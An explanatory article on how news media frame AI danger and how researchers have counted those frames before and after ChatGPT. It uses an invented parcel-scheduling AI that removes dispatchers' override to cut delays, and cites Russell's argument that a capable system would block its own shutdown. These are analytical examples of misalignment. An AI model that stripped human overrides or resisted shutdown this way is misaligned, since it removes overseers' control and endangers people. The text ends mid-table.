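# Sentience, malice, misalignment and misuse in news coverage of AI risk

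## How can a news story explain why AI is dangerous?

News stories that say artificial intelligence (AI) may be dangerous usually give a reason. The machine might become conscious, turn hostile, or carry out a badly chosen instruction too well, or people might use it to hurt others. Since the 2010s, communication researchers have counted these explanations in newspapers and broadcasts, and have used surveys and experiments to test whether they affect what the public and lawmakers believe. AI researchers have long complained that journalists write too much about conscious and hostile machines and too little about badly chosen goals. Whether the evidence supports that complaint, and whether it shows that coverage has changed, depends on what each researcher chose to count.

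Communication researchers call the explanation that a writer builds into a story its frame. Entman (1993) wrote in *Framing* that to frame something is to select some aspects of reality and make them more noticeable, meaningful or memorable to promote a particular reading. A writer can use a frame to define a problem, diagnose its cause, pass moral judgement and recommend a remedy. Entman's example was the cold war frame in American foreign news. Reporters who used it picked out certain civil wars as problems, named communist rebels as the source, condemned them as atheistic aggressors and recommended American support for the other side. He added that not every frame does all four, and that what a writer leaves out may matter as much as what the writer includes.

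News stories about dangerous AI give different causes for the danger. In the sentience frame, AI is dangerous because it becomes conscious or self-aware. In the malice frame, it is dangerous because it hates, resents or wants to harm people. In the misalignment frame, it is dangerous because it competently pursues a goal that differs from what people intended. In the misuse frame, it is dangerous because people use it to do harm.

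### One incident, four stories

In an invented incident, a parcel company uses an AI program to schedule its vans. Dispatchers can manually override it to hold vans back, and they do so on icy mornings. Because overrides cause delays, the program one day removes the dispatchers' permission to make them. Forty vans leave on untreated roads, and two drivers end up in hospital.

A reporter using the sentience frame might begin, "The software that runs a parcel company's vans has become self-aware, and on Tuesday it locked out the staff who could switch it off."

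With the malice frame: "For months the dispatchers had overruled the machine. On Tuesday it got its own back."

A story that uses the misalignment frame might read, "Engineers' only instruction to a scheduling program was to cut late deliveries. On Tuesday it did so by removing the button that keeps vans off icy roads."

A story using the misuse frame might read, "Managers who wanted their vans out in any weather used scheduling software to bypass their own dispatchers. Two drivers are in hospital."

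The ice, the vans and the injuries are the same in every version. The blame and the remedy are very different.

| Frame | Cause of the accident | Who or what is to blame | Remedy that follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentience | The program became conscious | The machine, or whoever let it wake | Build no machine that could become conscious |
| Malice | The program resented the dispatchers | The machine | Shut it down and keep machines weak |
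| Misalignment | The goal left out the drivers' safety | The engineers who set the goal | Rewrite the goal; put the override out of the program's reach |
| Misuse | Managers wanted the vans out regardless | The managers | Punish them; restrict who may run such a program |

Only the misalignment story fits the incident as described. The misuse story would fit instead if the managers had known that the program would lock the dispatchers out and had wanted that. A useful way to tell the two apart is to ask whether the people who set the goal would be content with the result.

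### How a badly chosen goal does harm

The misalignment story doesn't require the machine to have a mind, as a simple calculation shows (its numbers are also invented). Suppose the engineers score each plan by the total minutes that parcels arrive late, and the program carries out the plan with the lowest score. The program can change routes, departure times and the list of staff who may override a schedule, which nobody thought to exclude. For an icy day, it predicts 500 late minutes if dispatchers can hold vans back and 380 if they cannot, so it removes the dispatchers from the list. The calculation doesn't include drivers, so an injury to one adds nothing to a plan's score.

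If the engineers now add 1,000 points for every injury the program predicts, and it predicts 0.01 injuries with the override and 0.3 without, the scores become 510 and 680. The override stays, though the program is no kinder than before. If the engineers add only 400 points per injury, the scores are 504 and 500, and the override goes again. A goal can therefore include the right thing and still lead to harm because someone gave it slightly too little weight.

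Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook, gave the general form of the argument in a 2014 comment on Edge, an online forum for scientists. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford reprinted the core of it. His main worry was "not spooky emergent consciousness but simply the ability to make high-quality decisions", where quality means success by whatever measure the designer specified. If a system optimises a function of *n* variables but its objective depends on only *k* of them, it will often push the remaining ones to extreme values. Changing the ignored variables doesn't lower its score, so it will change them by any amount for even a tiny gain in a variable that counts. If people care about one of the ignored variables, such as the drivers' safety at the depot, the outcome can be very bad.

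Russell added that any sufficiently capable system will act to keep itself running and to gather resources, since both help it finish its task. For example, if staff switch off the depot program at noon, no parcel arrives on time after noon, so a plan that prevents the switch-off scores better. A reporter who saw only the behaviour could easily describe it as fear of death.

In a later answer on Edge, Russell put the distinction more briefly, saying that being better at making decisions is different from making better decisions. His example was a machine whose only goal is to maximise the number of paper clips. It might invent incredible technologies while turning all reachable matter into paper clips, but its decisions would still be "just plain dumb". The argument applies only if the program has the power to change the thing that matters and predicts well enough to find the harmful plan.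 A depot program with the same poor goal but no access to the permissions list would send out some reckless schedules, which dispatchers would cancel.

This account doesn't depend on consciousness. If the depot program had inner experience but kept the same goal and permissions, the scores would still be 500 and 380, and the vans would still go out. If a conscious program ran on the corrected goal, the override would stay in place. A reporter who writes only that a machine woke up has therefore not yet explained the danger, because the explanation also needs some account of the machine's goal.

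Films supply that missing step. *From Skynet to Siri* (Obozintsev, 2018) describes how the military system Skynet, in the *Terminator* series, becomes self-aware, its makers try to deactivate it, and it then treats humanity as a threat and sets out to exterminate it. Skynet becomes aware first, but it attacks humanity because its makers try to shut it down, and the depot program could get into the same conflict without any awareness.

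The word "self-aware" adds to the confusion because a headline may use it to mean either conscious or situationally aware. Researchers test for situational awareness by checking whether a model can report facts about itself and recognise whether it is being evaluated or in real use. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) separates this ability from consciousness and argues that a completely unconscious system could still be a risk if it can tell when people are watching and adapt its behaviour. Researchers can test for situational awareness by observing behaviour, but they can't test for consciousness that way.

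*Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)* (2026) dissents from the view that consciousness is irrelevant to AI risk. It describes an AI that believes itself conscious and concludes that morality requires favouring AIs over people in all circumstances, even if that means killing everyone. The AI would be doing what it believed was right. The paper's remedy is to build systems that are provably not conscious and have good reason to believe that they are not. This links consciousness to danger only indirectly, because the harm comes from the AI's belief, and an unconscious AI that falsely believed itself conscious would reach the same conclusion.

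### The complaint about the press

Russell's comment was part of a debate prompted by news reports. After reading coverage of Elon Musk's and Stephen Hawking's warnings about AI, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier responded in a November 2014 Edge talk, *The Myth Of AI*. He argued that the warnings were a version of the Frankenstein myth that distracted people from practical problems (Lanier, 2014). Russell had replied by early December, according to *Stuart Russell argues for a new approach to AI risk* (2014), a summary by CSER, a Cambridge centre he advised. Russell criticised the other contributors more than newspapers, saying they rebutted weak arguments, such as the idea that consciousness and evil intent would arise spontaneously, and ignored stronger ones about goals.

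A month later, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on AI safety, regretted in *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015) that most readers of news articles on AI risk probably learn only that "Stephen Hawking thinks AI is scary!" and miss the reasoning. People who associate AI with science fiction then picture researchers as mad scientists with a robot army.

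The plainest version comes from another non-profit, the Future of Life Institute. Its undated *The Top Myths About Advanced AI* criticises articles with headlines like "Stephen Hawking warns that rise of robots may be disastrous for mankind". It says such articles typically show an armed, evil-looking robot and suggest that robots will kill people because they have become "conscious and/or evil". Consciousness is irrelevant, it argues, because a pedestrian hit by a driverless car is no better off if the car feels nothing. Evil is irrelevant too, because the worry is competence, and people who flood an anthill to build a dam do not hate ants. A machine also doesn't need feelings to have a goal, in the sense that a heat-seeking missile has one.

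These are arguments about what the press should write, and none of the three organisations counted articles. All three worked to persuade people that advanced AI could be dangerous, so they had an interest in separating their case from the silliest version of it. The word "typically" reflects an impression, and the list's phrase "and/or" combines two explanations that a careful researcher would count separately.

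Lanier raised a more basic objection, that the cause may not matter. Suppose somebody works out how to 3-D print cheap assassination drones. Teenagers, terrorists or an algorithm might send them out. Lanier saw no difference that should concern anyone, because the danger lies in the device, which society has to control in any case. He has a point about drones, but the argument works poorly for the parcel depot, where the device that can kill is a van. Nobody will ban vans, and the company can prevent the next accident only if it knows whether to rewrite a goal or dismiss a manager.

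### Outcomes that sound like causes

"Loss of control" means that people can no longer stop or correct an AI system, whatever the cause. A conscious machine could bring it about, as could a hostile one, an indifferent one with a bad goal, or a weapon that works exactly as its makers intended. The Future of Life Institute's *Benefits & Risks of Artificial Intelligence* points out that armies would design autonomous weapons to be very hard to switch off, so that an enemy could not disable them, and that people might therefore lose control of a war.

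Existential risk is a risk of human extinction or permanent collapse. The term describes the size of the harm, not its cause, and writers often use it loosely even for size. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) found that Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, appeared in a 2023 article to treat "catastrophic risk", "extreme risk" and "existential threat" as synonyms, and it proposed keeping "existential" mainly for extinction. *Why They Disagree* (2025) broke the arguments of people who discuss AI risk into causal chains. On the pessimistic side, five chains from four speakers included AI minds too alien for people to understand, which need not be conscious. Four chains, also from four speakers, included a hostile uprising, and two included networks of AIs whose combined behaviour no designer foresaw. All of these chains ended in the destruction of humanity or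 an existential risk to it. A reporter who quotes only the last step of such a chain tells readers how bad the outcome could be but not what would cause it.

### One box for runaway technology

Researchers who study science news often start from a ready-made list of frames, which has the same weakness. *Communicating Climate Change* (Nisbet, 2009) traces the list to work by the sociologists William Gamson and Andre Modigliani on nuclear energy, which later researchers developed in studies of biotechnology. Matthew Nisbet's version has eight frames: social progress, economic development, morality and ethics, scientific uncertainty, public accountability, a middle way between opposing camps, conflict and strategy, and one called "Pandora's box", "Frankenstein's monster" or "runaway science". According to *A Typology of Frames Specific to Science-Related Issues*, by Nisbet and Scheufele, the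 last frame covers calls for precaution in the face of possible catastrophe, technology that is out of control, and the fatalistic view that there is "no turning back".

One category was enough for coverage of nuclear power. *The China Syndrome*, a film in which a reactor comes close to meltdown, came out twelve days before the Three Mile Island accident of March 1979, and *Time* magazine then put the damaged plant on its cover under the words "Nuclear Nightmare". Nisbet classes this as runaway technology, or Pandora's box, in which a technology becomes a monster beyond citizens' control. "Runaway" had only one sense here, because nobody thought the reactor had become conscious or malicious. Applied to AI, the same category covers the sentience, malice and misalignment stories about the parcel depot without distinguishing between them. The misuse story could go under public accountability,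 which includes the abuse of science, or under Pandora's box as well if the reporter sounded alarmed enough.

The category has included articles at least that mixed. Obozintsev's master's thesis at the University of Delaware gives as examples a 2017 *USA Today* piece quoting Musk's view that AI would be the most likely cause of a third world war, and a November 2014 *New York Times* article on automated weapons, which people build on purpose but might find increasingly hard to control. Nisbet himself warns against reading a policy position into any of the eight frames, since each can carry arguments for, against or neutral. Counting the articles in the category therefore measures the amount of alarm, but not what the articles see as the cause of the danger or which policy they support.

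### How researchers count frames

Such counts come from content analysis, the systematic sorting of texts into defined categories. Obozintsev's thesis is small enough to illustrate each step.

Obozintsev searched a news database for articles and television segments from 2007 to 2017 with "artificial intelligence" in the headline or opening. The search returned 632 results from three national newspapers and CNN, but none from Fox News or MSNBC, which Obozintsev had also planned to include. Obozintsev then randomly selected a tenth of the items from each outlet, 64 in all. The search excluded stories about "killer robots" that didn't use the phrase "artificial intelligence" in the headline or opening.

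The researcher next chooses the unit, the piece of text that gets a label. Here it was the whole article or segment. Other researchers label single sentences, which can give very different totals for the same newspaper. The researcher then writes a codebook, which must define each category, or code, well enough for a stranger to apply it. Obozintsev used Nisbet's eight frames, plus a code for references to fictional AI, and allowed an article to carry several codes at once. Entman had warned that when coders then count the labels, they often treat every mention as equally prominent, so that a passing phrase counts as much as a headline.

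Finally, a second person codes some of the same texts, to find out how far the labels depend on who is reading. The simplest measure is the percentage of cases in which the two coders agree, and it flatters rare codes. Take 100 invented articles, of which each coder puts 7 under some rare frame. They agree on 2 of those and disagree on 10 articles, so they agree on 90 articles out of 100. But two people who each scattered 7 labels at random would agree on about 87. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is

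κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ the agreement to expect by chance. In the example it comes to (0.90 − 0.87) / (1 − 0.87), or about 0.23 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

Obozintsev's second coder checked a fifth of the sample, about 13 items. Agreement passed 80 per cent for every frame except scientific uncertainty, but kappa was also low for the Pandora's box frame, and Obozintsev concedes that agreement on that frame may have been largely due to chance. With 13 items, changing one label moves the percentage by almost eight points.

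Better coders would not solve the problem with the category itself. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a team codes 100 articles as "loss of control" in each of two years.

| Explanation in the article | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sentience | 60 | 20 |
| Malice | 20 | 20 |
| Misalignment | 20 | 60 |
| Total under the code "loss of control" | 100 | 100 |

The published chart would be a flat line, even though coverage had shifted from mostly conscious machines to mostly bad goals, the change that Russell and the Future of Life Institute wanted. If the total had doubled instead, the chart would look the same whether the extra hundred articles were all about sentience or all about misalignment. The coders might agree on every article, because coder agreement measures whether people apply a definition the same way, and here the definition is at fault. Only someone who recoded the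 200 articles with separate codes for the three explanations would find the reversal.

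## How was AI danger reported before ChatGPT?

None of the main counts of AI stories published before OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 has separate codes for sentience, malice and misalignment. The researchers measured how alarming the coverage was, what subjects it dealt with and sometimes how often people, rather than machines, posed the danger. The articles they counted date from 2021 at the latest. Their results can still be used to test the common belief that killer robots filled the news in those years. Zachary Lipton, then an assistant professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, called AI coverage "sensationalised crap" in the *Guardian*. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* reports that many technologists complain in private of relentlessly negative stories obsessed with "killer robots".

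### Skynet as a definition

Later researchers have mostly compared their results with *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), in which Ethan Fast of Stanford and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft studied *New York Times* coverage. They downloaded everything the newspaper published from January 1986 to the middle of 2016, more than three million articles, and kept the more than 8,000 paragraphs that contained "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". Three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, rated each paragraph's attitude from pessimistic to optimistic and marked which hopes and concerns on a list it expressed.

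One of those concerns was "loss of control", which Fast and Horvitz defined as people losing control of powerful AI systems, with "Skynet or 'Ex Machina' scenarios" as examples. *Ex Machina* is a film about a humanlike robot that manipulates a man into helping it escape. Both examples involve machines with minds of their own, but a worker could also have ticked the box for Russell's paper-clip machine. The code therefore combines sentience, malice and misalignment, and the examples may have made workers quicker to notice the first two.

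Some stories about badly chosen goals were probably coded under other concerns on the list, such as AI that lacks ethical reasoning or a "singularity" (the supposed moment when machines overtake human intelligence) that harms humanity. One 2015 article on why Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking were worried was coded under missing ethics because its writer feared that decision-making machines would have no morality. The code for military applications, with killer drones as an example, comes closest to the misuse frame, though it would also cover a war that began by accident.

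The workers found loss of control 231 times in thirty years, an average of fewer than eight times a year. Its share of all articles about AI, however, more than tripled between the 1980s and the last years of the study. Fast and Horvitz illustrate the rise with a 2009 article about computer scientists who were debating limits on research that might cost people control over systems used for anything "from waging war to chatting with customers". Nothing in that passage suggests a conscious or spiteful machine. But the workers also found more and more mentions of AI in fiction over the period, and with so few cases a year, a few film reviews would raise the share as easily as a few interviews with worried scientists.

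The way the team applied the code adds to the uncertainty. A paragraph counted if just one of the three workers had ticked the concern. Fast and Horvitz checked that rule on the military code only, by reading every paragraph that at least one worker had ticked for it:

| Votes required | Share of counted paragraphs that were genuine | Share of known genuine paragraphs that the rule caught |
|---|---|---|
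| One | 81% | 100% |
| Two | 100% | 59% |
| Three | 100% | 18% |

The 100 per cent in the first row was automatic, because nobody looked for genuine paragraphs that all three workers had missed. The other two rows show how little the workers agreed. Two of the three missed the danger in about four in ten genuine military paragraphs, and killer drones are easier to recognise than a loss of control. The researchers chose the lenient rule because a stricter one would have removed nearly all mentions of the rare concerns, which is a fair reason. If the loss-of-control code was as accurate as the military one, which nobody checked, about 187 of the 231 mentions were genuine.

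To check whether the trend held outside one newspaper, the researchers trained a program on the labelled paragraphs to recognise concern about loss of control from a text's vocabulary. They then ran it on every Reddit post from 2010 to 2015 that contained "artificial intelligence". In a test on 100 posts, about eight in ten of those it flagged did express the concern. The Reddit curve resembled the newspaper's over the same years, so the rise was not confined to one group of editors, though Reddit users may have been discussing the same news. Because the program learned the category from the Mechanical Turk workers' labels, it also mixed together different causes of loss of control.

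### Vague threats and definite harms

Chuan, Tsai and Cho (2019) used a wider sample in *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers*. They found 2,485 articles containing "artificial intelligence" in *USA Today*, the *New York Times*, the *Los Angeles Times*, the *New York Post* and the *Washington Post* from January 2009 to mid-September 2018. They sampled 399 of these in proportion to each newspaper's and each year's output. Three graduate students labelled each article as a whole with one main topic, any further topics, and the risks and benefits mentioned. Their agreement on a trial set of 40 articles averaged 0.8, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

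The main topic was business and the economy in 143 articles, science and technology in 96, "threat" in 34 and science fiction in 15. Threat and science fiction together made up about one in eight articles. Half of the threat articles also discussed benefits.

Chuan and colleagues gave misuse its own risk code, so their categories can separate it from the other frames. Their codes for dangerous machines were "threat to human existence", "run-away-train" and "Pandora's box", the last of which covered unforeseeable risks. None of these codes specifies a cause, so they don't distinguish between sentience, malice and misalignment.

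The coders also scored, on a three-point scale, how specifically articles described each risk and benefit. Misuse, job losses, ethical problems, privacy and the technology's shortcomings all scored higher than any benefit. Existential, runaway and unforeseeable risks scored relatively low. That fits MIRI's complaint that readers learned Hawking was frightened without learning why, but the low scores may also reflect a lack of events to describe. A reporter could name a man who lost his job and the factory that dismissed him, while before 2018 there had been no AI catastrophe to cover. Articles about threats also tended to discuss AI in general, whereas business articles described particular events such as a product launch. The scores don't show whether reporters left out an explanation they could have given.

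The trends in this sample are less reliable for the early years than for the later ones. The yearly percentages imply that it contains only 10 articles from 2014, against 142 from 2018, so a single article could change a 2014 figure by ten percentage points. The share of articles that touched on ethics rose from 8.1 per cent in 2017 to 26.8 per cent in 2018, and threat also reached its highest share in 2018.

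In *Where exactly between utopia and dystopia?*, Cools, Van Gorp and Opgenhaffen (2022) collected 10,089 articles on AI and automation published in the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* from 1985 to 2020. They read 1,039 of them by hand and identified ten frames from that reading, rather than starting from a list. The frames range from "Gate to heaven", in which technology frees people from work altogether, to "Frankenstein monster". The most prominent were "Helping hand" (AI as a useful tool), "Shortcoming" (it doesn't work properly) and "Conflict".

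In the Frankenstein frame, AI is a crucial threat to humankind, mostly because people have lost control of it. But the example Cools and colleagues give is a machine that takes over jobs, and the frame was especially common in articles about work. The next frame up the scale is "Kasparov syndrome", presumably named after the chess champion whom IBM's Deep Blue computer beat in 1997. It covers the fear that machines will overrule people, and its example is a parcel department where automation leads to job losses. The two frames differ in whether people have already lost control or may lose it in future. A program that locks out a dispatcher and a machine that replaces a parcel sorter would fall under the same heading. These categories therefore can't separate sentience, malice, misalignment and misuse from one another, and they mix all four with unemployment. The researchers give no figure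 for coder agreement.

Cools and colleagues found that coverage was more dystopian until the end of the 1990s and more utopian afterwards. This appears to contradict Fast and Horvitz, who found two to three times as many optimistic articles as pessimistic ones throughout, with fear of losing control on the rise. Both could be right, because a search for "automation" returns decades of stories about layoffs that a search for "AI" and "robot" would partly miss. A rare fear can also become more common while the general tone improves.

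### Misuse under other names

Misuse was easier to count than the other causes because it involved recognisable applications such as weapons, surveillance and fake videos. Ouchchy, Coin and Dubljević (2020), in *AI in the headlines*, searched a news database for English-language articles from 2013 onwards that used a term for AI within two words of a term for ethics or morality. After removing duplicates, broadcast transcripts, items about fiction and irrelevant items, they had 254 articles from newspapers, magazines and blogs. More than half were from 2018.

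They found 75 different ethical issues, mentioned 563 times in all. The most common was prejudice in algorithms, with 57 mentions, followed by privacy with 55. The two issues closest to the misuse frame, weaponisation (29) and "AI abuse" (27), together came up about as often as prejudice. When articles discussed matters of life and death, the subject was usually military AI.

It is harder to tell how often coverage attributed the danger to the machine itself. Ouchchy and colleagues put 308 of the 563 mentions in a group called "undesired results". They introduce this group with the danger of AI "going rogue", but it also includes prejudice, privacy and job losses. Its subgroup "control of AI" describes an outcome. A separate group, "human-like AI", comes closer to the sentience frame than anything in the other studies, and it ranked seventh of nine by number of mentions. But a humanlike robot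 need not be conscious, and the search excluded fiction, where most conscious robots appear.

Another team used a computer program to sort 3,098 articles into fourteen clusters by vocabulary. The articles were published between January 2010 and May 2021 in the *New York Times*, the *Guardian* and the technology sites *Wired* and *Gizmodo*. The researchers named the clusters after their most typical words. Among them were business and finance, health care, governance, AI weapons and "robots in culture". Two people labelled 210 articles by hand and agreed with the program's choice of cluster in 90 per cent of cases. This method groups articles by subject rather than by how they explain the danger, so a story about a general who misuses a drone would be grouped with one about a drone that picks the wrong target.

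The same team made lists of phrases that signalled four risks: biased data, surveillance, cyber-attacks and false information. More than half of the articles mentioned at least one, and bias was the most frequent. Several of these risks involve people using AI to do harm. The lists had no entry for a machine that escapes control, so the study did not measure how mentions of bias compared with fears of a takeover.

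Concern about social bias also seems to have driven some of the hostility to AI at the end of the decade. *Partisan Media Sentiment Toward Artificial Intelligence* measured the emotional tone of 7,840 articles from liberal and conservative American outlets, published between May 2019 and May 2021 according to Virginia Tech's *How certain media talks about artificial intelligence* (2023). The liberal outlets were more averse to AI, and a statistical analysis attributed the gap to their greater concern that it would magnify social biases. Sentiment worsened after a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd, a Black man, in May 2020, setting off protests across the United States, and this change had more to do with concern about racism than with *Terminator* headlines.

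### Killer robots or business news?

In the American sample of 399 articles, business was the main topic more than four times as often as threat, contrary to the belief that killer robots dominated the news. Most counts that measured tone did not find coverage mainly negative. *Population health AI researchers' perceptions of the public portrayal of AI* classed 78 of 90 mostly British newspaper articles on AI in health as positive and 4 as negative. Obozintsev found that most stories in a small American sample were positive, even though Pandora's box was one of the two most common frames. Brennen, Howard and Nielsen found that British coverage relied heavily on industry sources.

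*Covering Technology Risks and Responsibility* (Brantner and Saurwein, 2021) used the largest sample, 45,034 Austrian news reports from 1991 to 2018 that mentioned automation, robots, algorithms or artificial intelligence. The tone was optimistic overall. Algorithms had the most negative associations, while robots received the most favourable coverage and the fewest mentions of risk. This suggests that reporters were not preoccupied with killer robots, possibly because most robot stories were about factories and hospitals. Findings also depend on the search term, since a search for "robot" alone would have found more favourable coverage than a search for "algorithm" alone.

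In *Sentiment Analysis of the News Media on Artificial Intelligence*, Garvey and Maskal (2020) coined the name "Terminator Syndrome" for the belief that negative coverage, particularly images from the *Terminator* films, is to blame for public fear of AI. They worried that scientists who held this belief would avoid journalists and the public. They ran Google's sentiment software, which scores how positive or negative a text's language is, on news from 1956 to 2018 and found no support for the claim that coverage was negative.

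That result is weaker evidence than the hand counts, because the software measures emotional language. It could score a delighted review of a film in which robots exterminate humanity as positive and a sober report on a successful cancer test as negative. Fast and Horvitz paid people to judge optimism because they thought ordinary sentiment analysis doesn't capture it. Their workers agreed only 70 per cent of the time on whether a text was optimistic or pessimistic.

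Overlap among the studies is another reason not to dismiss the complaint entirely. *New York Times* articles made up the whole of the first sample and well over half of the pool behind the 399, and they appear again in the studies by Cools and colleagues and by the team that clustered articles. The studies therefore agree partly because they counted the same newspaper. Coverage was also becoming more critical. In the clustered articles, the tone grew more critical over time, and the *New York Times* and the *Guardian* scored slightly below neutral while *Wired* and *Gizmodo* scored above it. Among the articles on ethics, 55 were critical, 26 were enthusiastic and 173 were balanced or neutral, though a search for ethics is bound to find more misgivings than a search for AI.

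Chuan and colleagues also sampled articles in proportion to each year's output, so their figures imply that the five newspapers published about fourteen times as many articles mentioning AI in the first eight and a half months of 2018 as in all of 2014. If the share of threat stories had stayed the same, a regular reader would still have seen about fourteen times as many of them. Someone who remembered more killer robots in the news could therefore have been right even if such stories made up no more of AI coverage than before.

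Some researchers also looked only at the coverage that worried them. *Reading risk in online news articles about artificial intelligence*, a master's thesis by Jones (2015), studied online articles from the *New York Times*, the *Guardian*, the *Sydney Morning Herald* and the *Toronto Star*. It opens by claiming that recent reporting had turned away from present uses of AI towards future machines that would surpass human intelligence. Jones examined how writers described that prospect, under the headings of competition, nature and artifice, but did not count how common it was. Chuan and colleagues found that science and technology was the main topic of 11 of their 24 articles from 2015, the year of the thesis.

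The mood of the coverage is a separate question from whether its focus moved from conscious and hostile machines to bad goals and misuse. The categories allow only a partial answer to the second question.

| Study | Sample | Nearest category to a dangerous machine | Frames it can separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast and Horvitz | 8,000+ paragraphs, one US newspaper, 1986–2016 | Loss of control | Misuse, roughly, through the military code |
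| Chuan and colleagues | 399 articles, five US newspapers, 2009–2018 | Threat to existence; runaway train; Pandora's box | Misuse |
| Cools and colleagues | 1,039 articles, two US newspapers, 1985–2020 | Frankenstein monster; Kasparov syndrome | None |
| Ouchchy and colleagues | 254 articles on AI ethics, 2014–2018 | Control of AI; human-like AI | Misuse; sentience only by a loose proxy |
| Computer clustering of four outlets | 3,098 articles, 2010–2021 | None | Some forms of misuse |
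| Garvey and Maskal | News from 1956–2018 | None; measures tone | None |
| Brantner and Saurwein | 45,034 Austrian reports, 1991–2018 | None; compares technologies | None in that comparison |

Only misuse can be tracked in these studies, and no two of them define it the same way. None of their results would show a shift in coverage from malice to misalignment.

### Tabloids, television and pictures

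The complaint about killer robots is most plausible for popular newspapers, which these researchers hardly studied. The *New York Post* was the only tabloid among the five American titles, and it supplied 14 of the 2,485 articles, or two or three in a proportional sample of 399. Cools and colleagues list the absence of popular titles as a limitation of their study. The partisan comparison did include the *New York Post*, but it measured emotional tone, not explanations. The table has no separate results for any British tabloid. Tabloids may have published little about AI, since a German team that looked into them for a study of pictures found few illustrated articles on the subject.

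There is almost as little evidence on television. Ouchchy and colleagues excluded radio and television transcripts, and Obozintsev's small sample included only one cable news network. The Austrian corpus contains transcripts of daily newscasts but combines them with newspapers and magazines, so the overall results don't show whether broadcasters covered AI differently.

Pictures may matter more than either, because a reader can take in a red-eyed robot without reading the article. When Lock proposed a project on the subject in *The robot or the brain?* in 2022, the evidence that news outlets kept illustrating AI with humanoid robots and brains was anecdotal, and content analyses of the images were lacking. The German team of Leidecker-Sandmann, Lüders and colleagues has since supplied one in *More than humanoid robots and cyborgs?*, which examines pictures in six national newspapers and magazines.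 For 2019, one part of the sample, the team found 125 illustrated articles with "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in the headline or subtitle, with 150 pictures in total.

The coders listed 219 things shown in the 150 pictures. People made up 44 per cent, robots 16 per cent and computers 9 per cent. The people were usually the subjects of the article, such as a researcher or a company founder. The list included about 35 robots, so robots appeared in at most about a quarter of the pictures.

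Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues describe two earlier studies that complicate that answer. Kong (2019) compared news photographs and found people in 72 per cent of the *New York Times* pictures and 85 per cent of those in *China Daily*. Pictures that showed the AI itself, though, typically showed a humanoid robot. Zhai and colleagues used software to sort pictures from the website AI Topics, and found that robots were the most common type and became more frequent between 2015 and 2019. The critics may therefore have been right that illustrators who wanted to show AI used a robot, but wrong to assume that most editors tried to show AI at all. The robots were not necessarily hostile either, as Kong found that the pictures conveyed a fairly positive attitude.

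None of these studies counted *Terminator* stills in newspapers. The Reuters Institute confirms that some articles carry one, but Garvey and Maskal tested only the tone of the words. *See Spot save lives*, a study of four-legged robots, found 400 mentions of *Terminator* and 1,041 of the dystopian television series *Black Mirror* in tweets about them. According to the study, people who mentioned *Terminator* or Skynet were often suspicious of the links between the robots' maker, Boston Dynamics, the military and Google, which owned the company at the time. Classifying all of these tweets under malice would therefore mistake some people's worries about the military and companies for a fear of machines.

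## What changed in the coverage after ChatGPT?

The most obvious change after ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022 was that news outlets published more articles about AI. Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) found in *Disappointment or hype?* that the number of articles about AI in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal* fell after 2019 and then rose sharply in 2023. On a group of popular free news sites, the monthly average rose from 132 articles in the half-year before the launch to 842 in the half-year after.

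The figures for the popular sites come from *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024), which also compared the content of the two half-years using the same categories. Most other researchers either stopped before the launch or combined the years before and after it, so the evidence that explanations of AI's dangers changed depends heavily on this one study.

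### Eighteen popular sites

Ryazanov and colleagues took a ranking of the 25 most visited English-language news sites and dropped those that require a subscription, including the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post*. The remaining 18 include the BBC, CNN, Fox News, *Forbes*, five Indian sites, and three tabloids, the *Daily Mail*, the *Daily Mirror* and the *Sun*. Earlier researchers had rarely studied tabloids of this kind. The team searched Google for articles published between 31 May 2022 and 31 May 2023. After removing duplicates and irrelevant results, they had 5,846 articles that mentioned AI, from which they took the 49,120 sentences that mention it by name.

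The mix of sites changed along with the volume. Only about 1 per cent of the Fox News articles date from before the launch, and the Indian sites published roughly ten times as much after it. The published comparison pools all 18 sites, so some of the difference between the two periods may come from sites that were new to the subject rather than from a change of tone at sites that already covered it.

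To sort so many sentences, the researchers used a program that recognises semantic frames, which have little to do with Entman's frames. A semantic frame is a type of situation with a fixed set of roles. In the sentence "Engineers warned managers that the AI could lock dispatchers out", the word "warned" signals the frame Warning, in which the engineers are the speaker, the managers are the addressee and the rest is the message. The program marked 420,155 such frames. It would also mark a Warning if the engineers had warned managers that the AI hated the dispatchers, so it can find talk of danger but can't identify the cause of the danger.

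### More warnings, vaguer dangers

Ryazanov and colleagues picked 19 frames related to danger, among them Weapon, Killing, Theft and Warning. The program had marked these 861 times before ChatGPT's launch and 8,146 times after it. Their share of all frames rose from 1.76 to 2.19 per cent, and the share of articles with at least one rose from 37.7 to 44.8 per cent.

Three frames account for the whole net increase. The share of Warning tripled, that of Risky situation (evoked by words such as "risk" and "harm") grew to 1.87 times its earlier level, and that of Being at risk grew to 1.39 times. The popular sites reported more on people issuing warnings, but their sentences about AI did not become significantly more violent, as Killing, Weapon, Catastrophe and Military showed no statistically significant change.

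Two coders, a computer scientist and a social scientist, then read 200 sentences from each half, all containing at least one danger frame. They judged whether each sentence presented AI as the source of the danger, a remedy for it, or neither. The computer scientist coded AI as the source in 35 per cent of the earlier sentences and 64 per cent of the later ones, and the social scientist did so in 31 and 67.5 per cent. They agreed on about four in five sentences in both halves, with a kappa of 0.68 before the launch and 0.64 after it, which is respectable for a judgement of this kind.

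The coders also sorted the sentences that made AI the source by type of danger:

| Type of danger | Before: computer scientist | Before: social scientist | After: computer scientist | After: social scientist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
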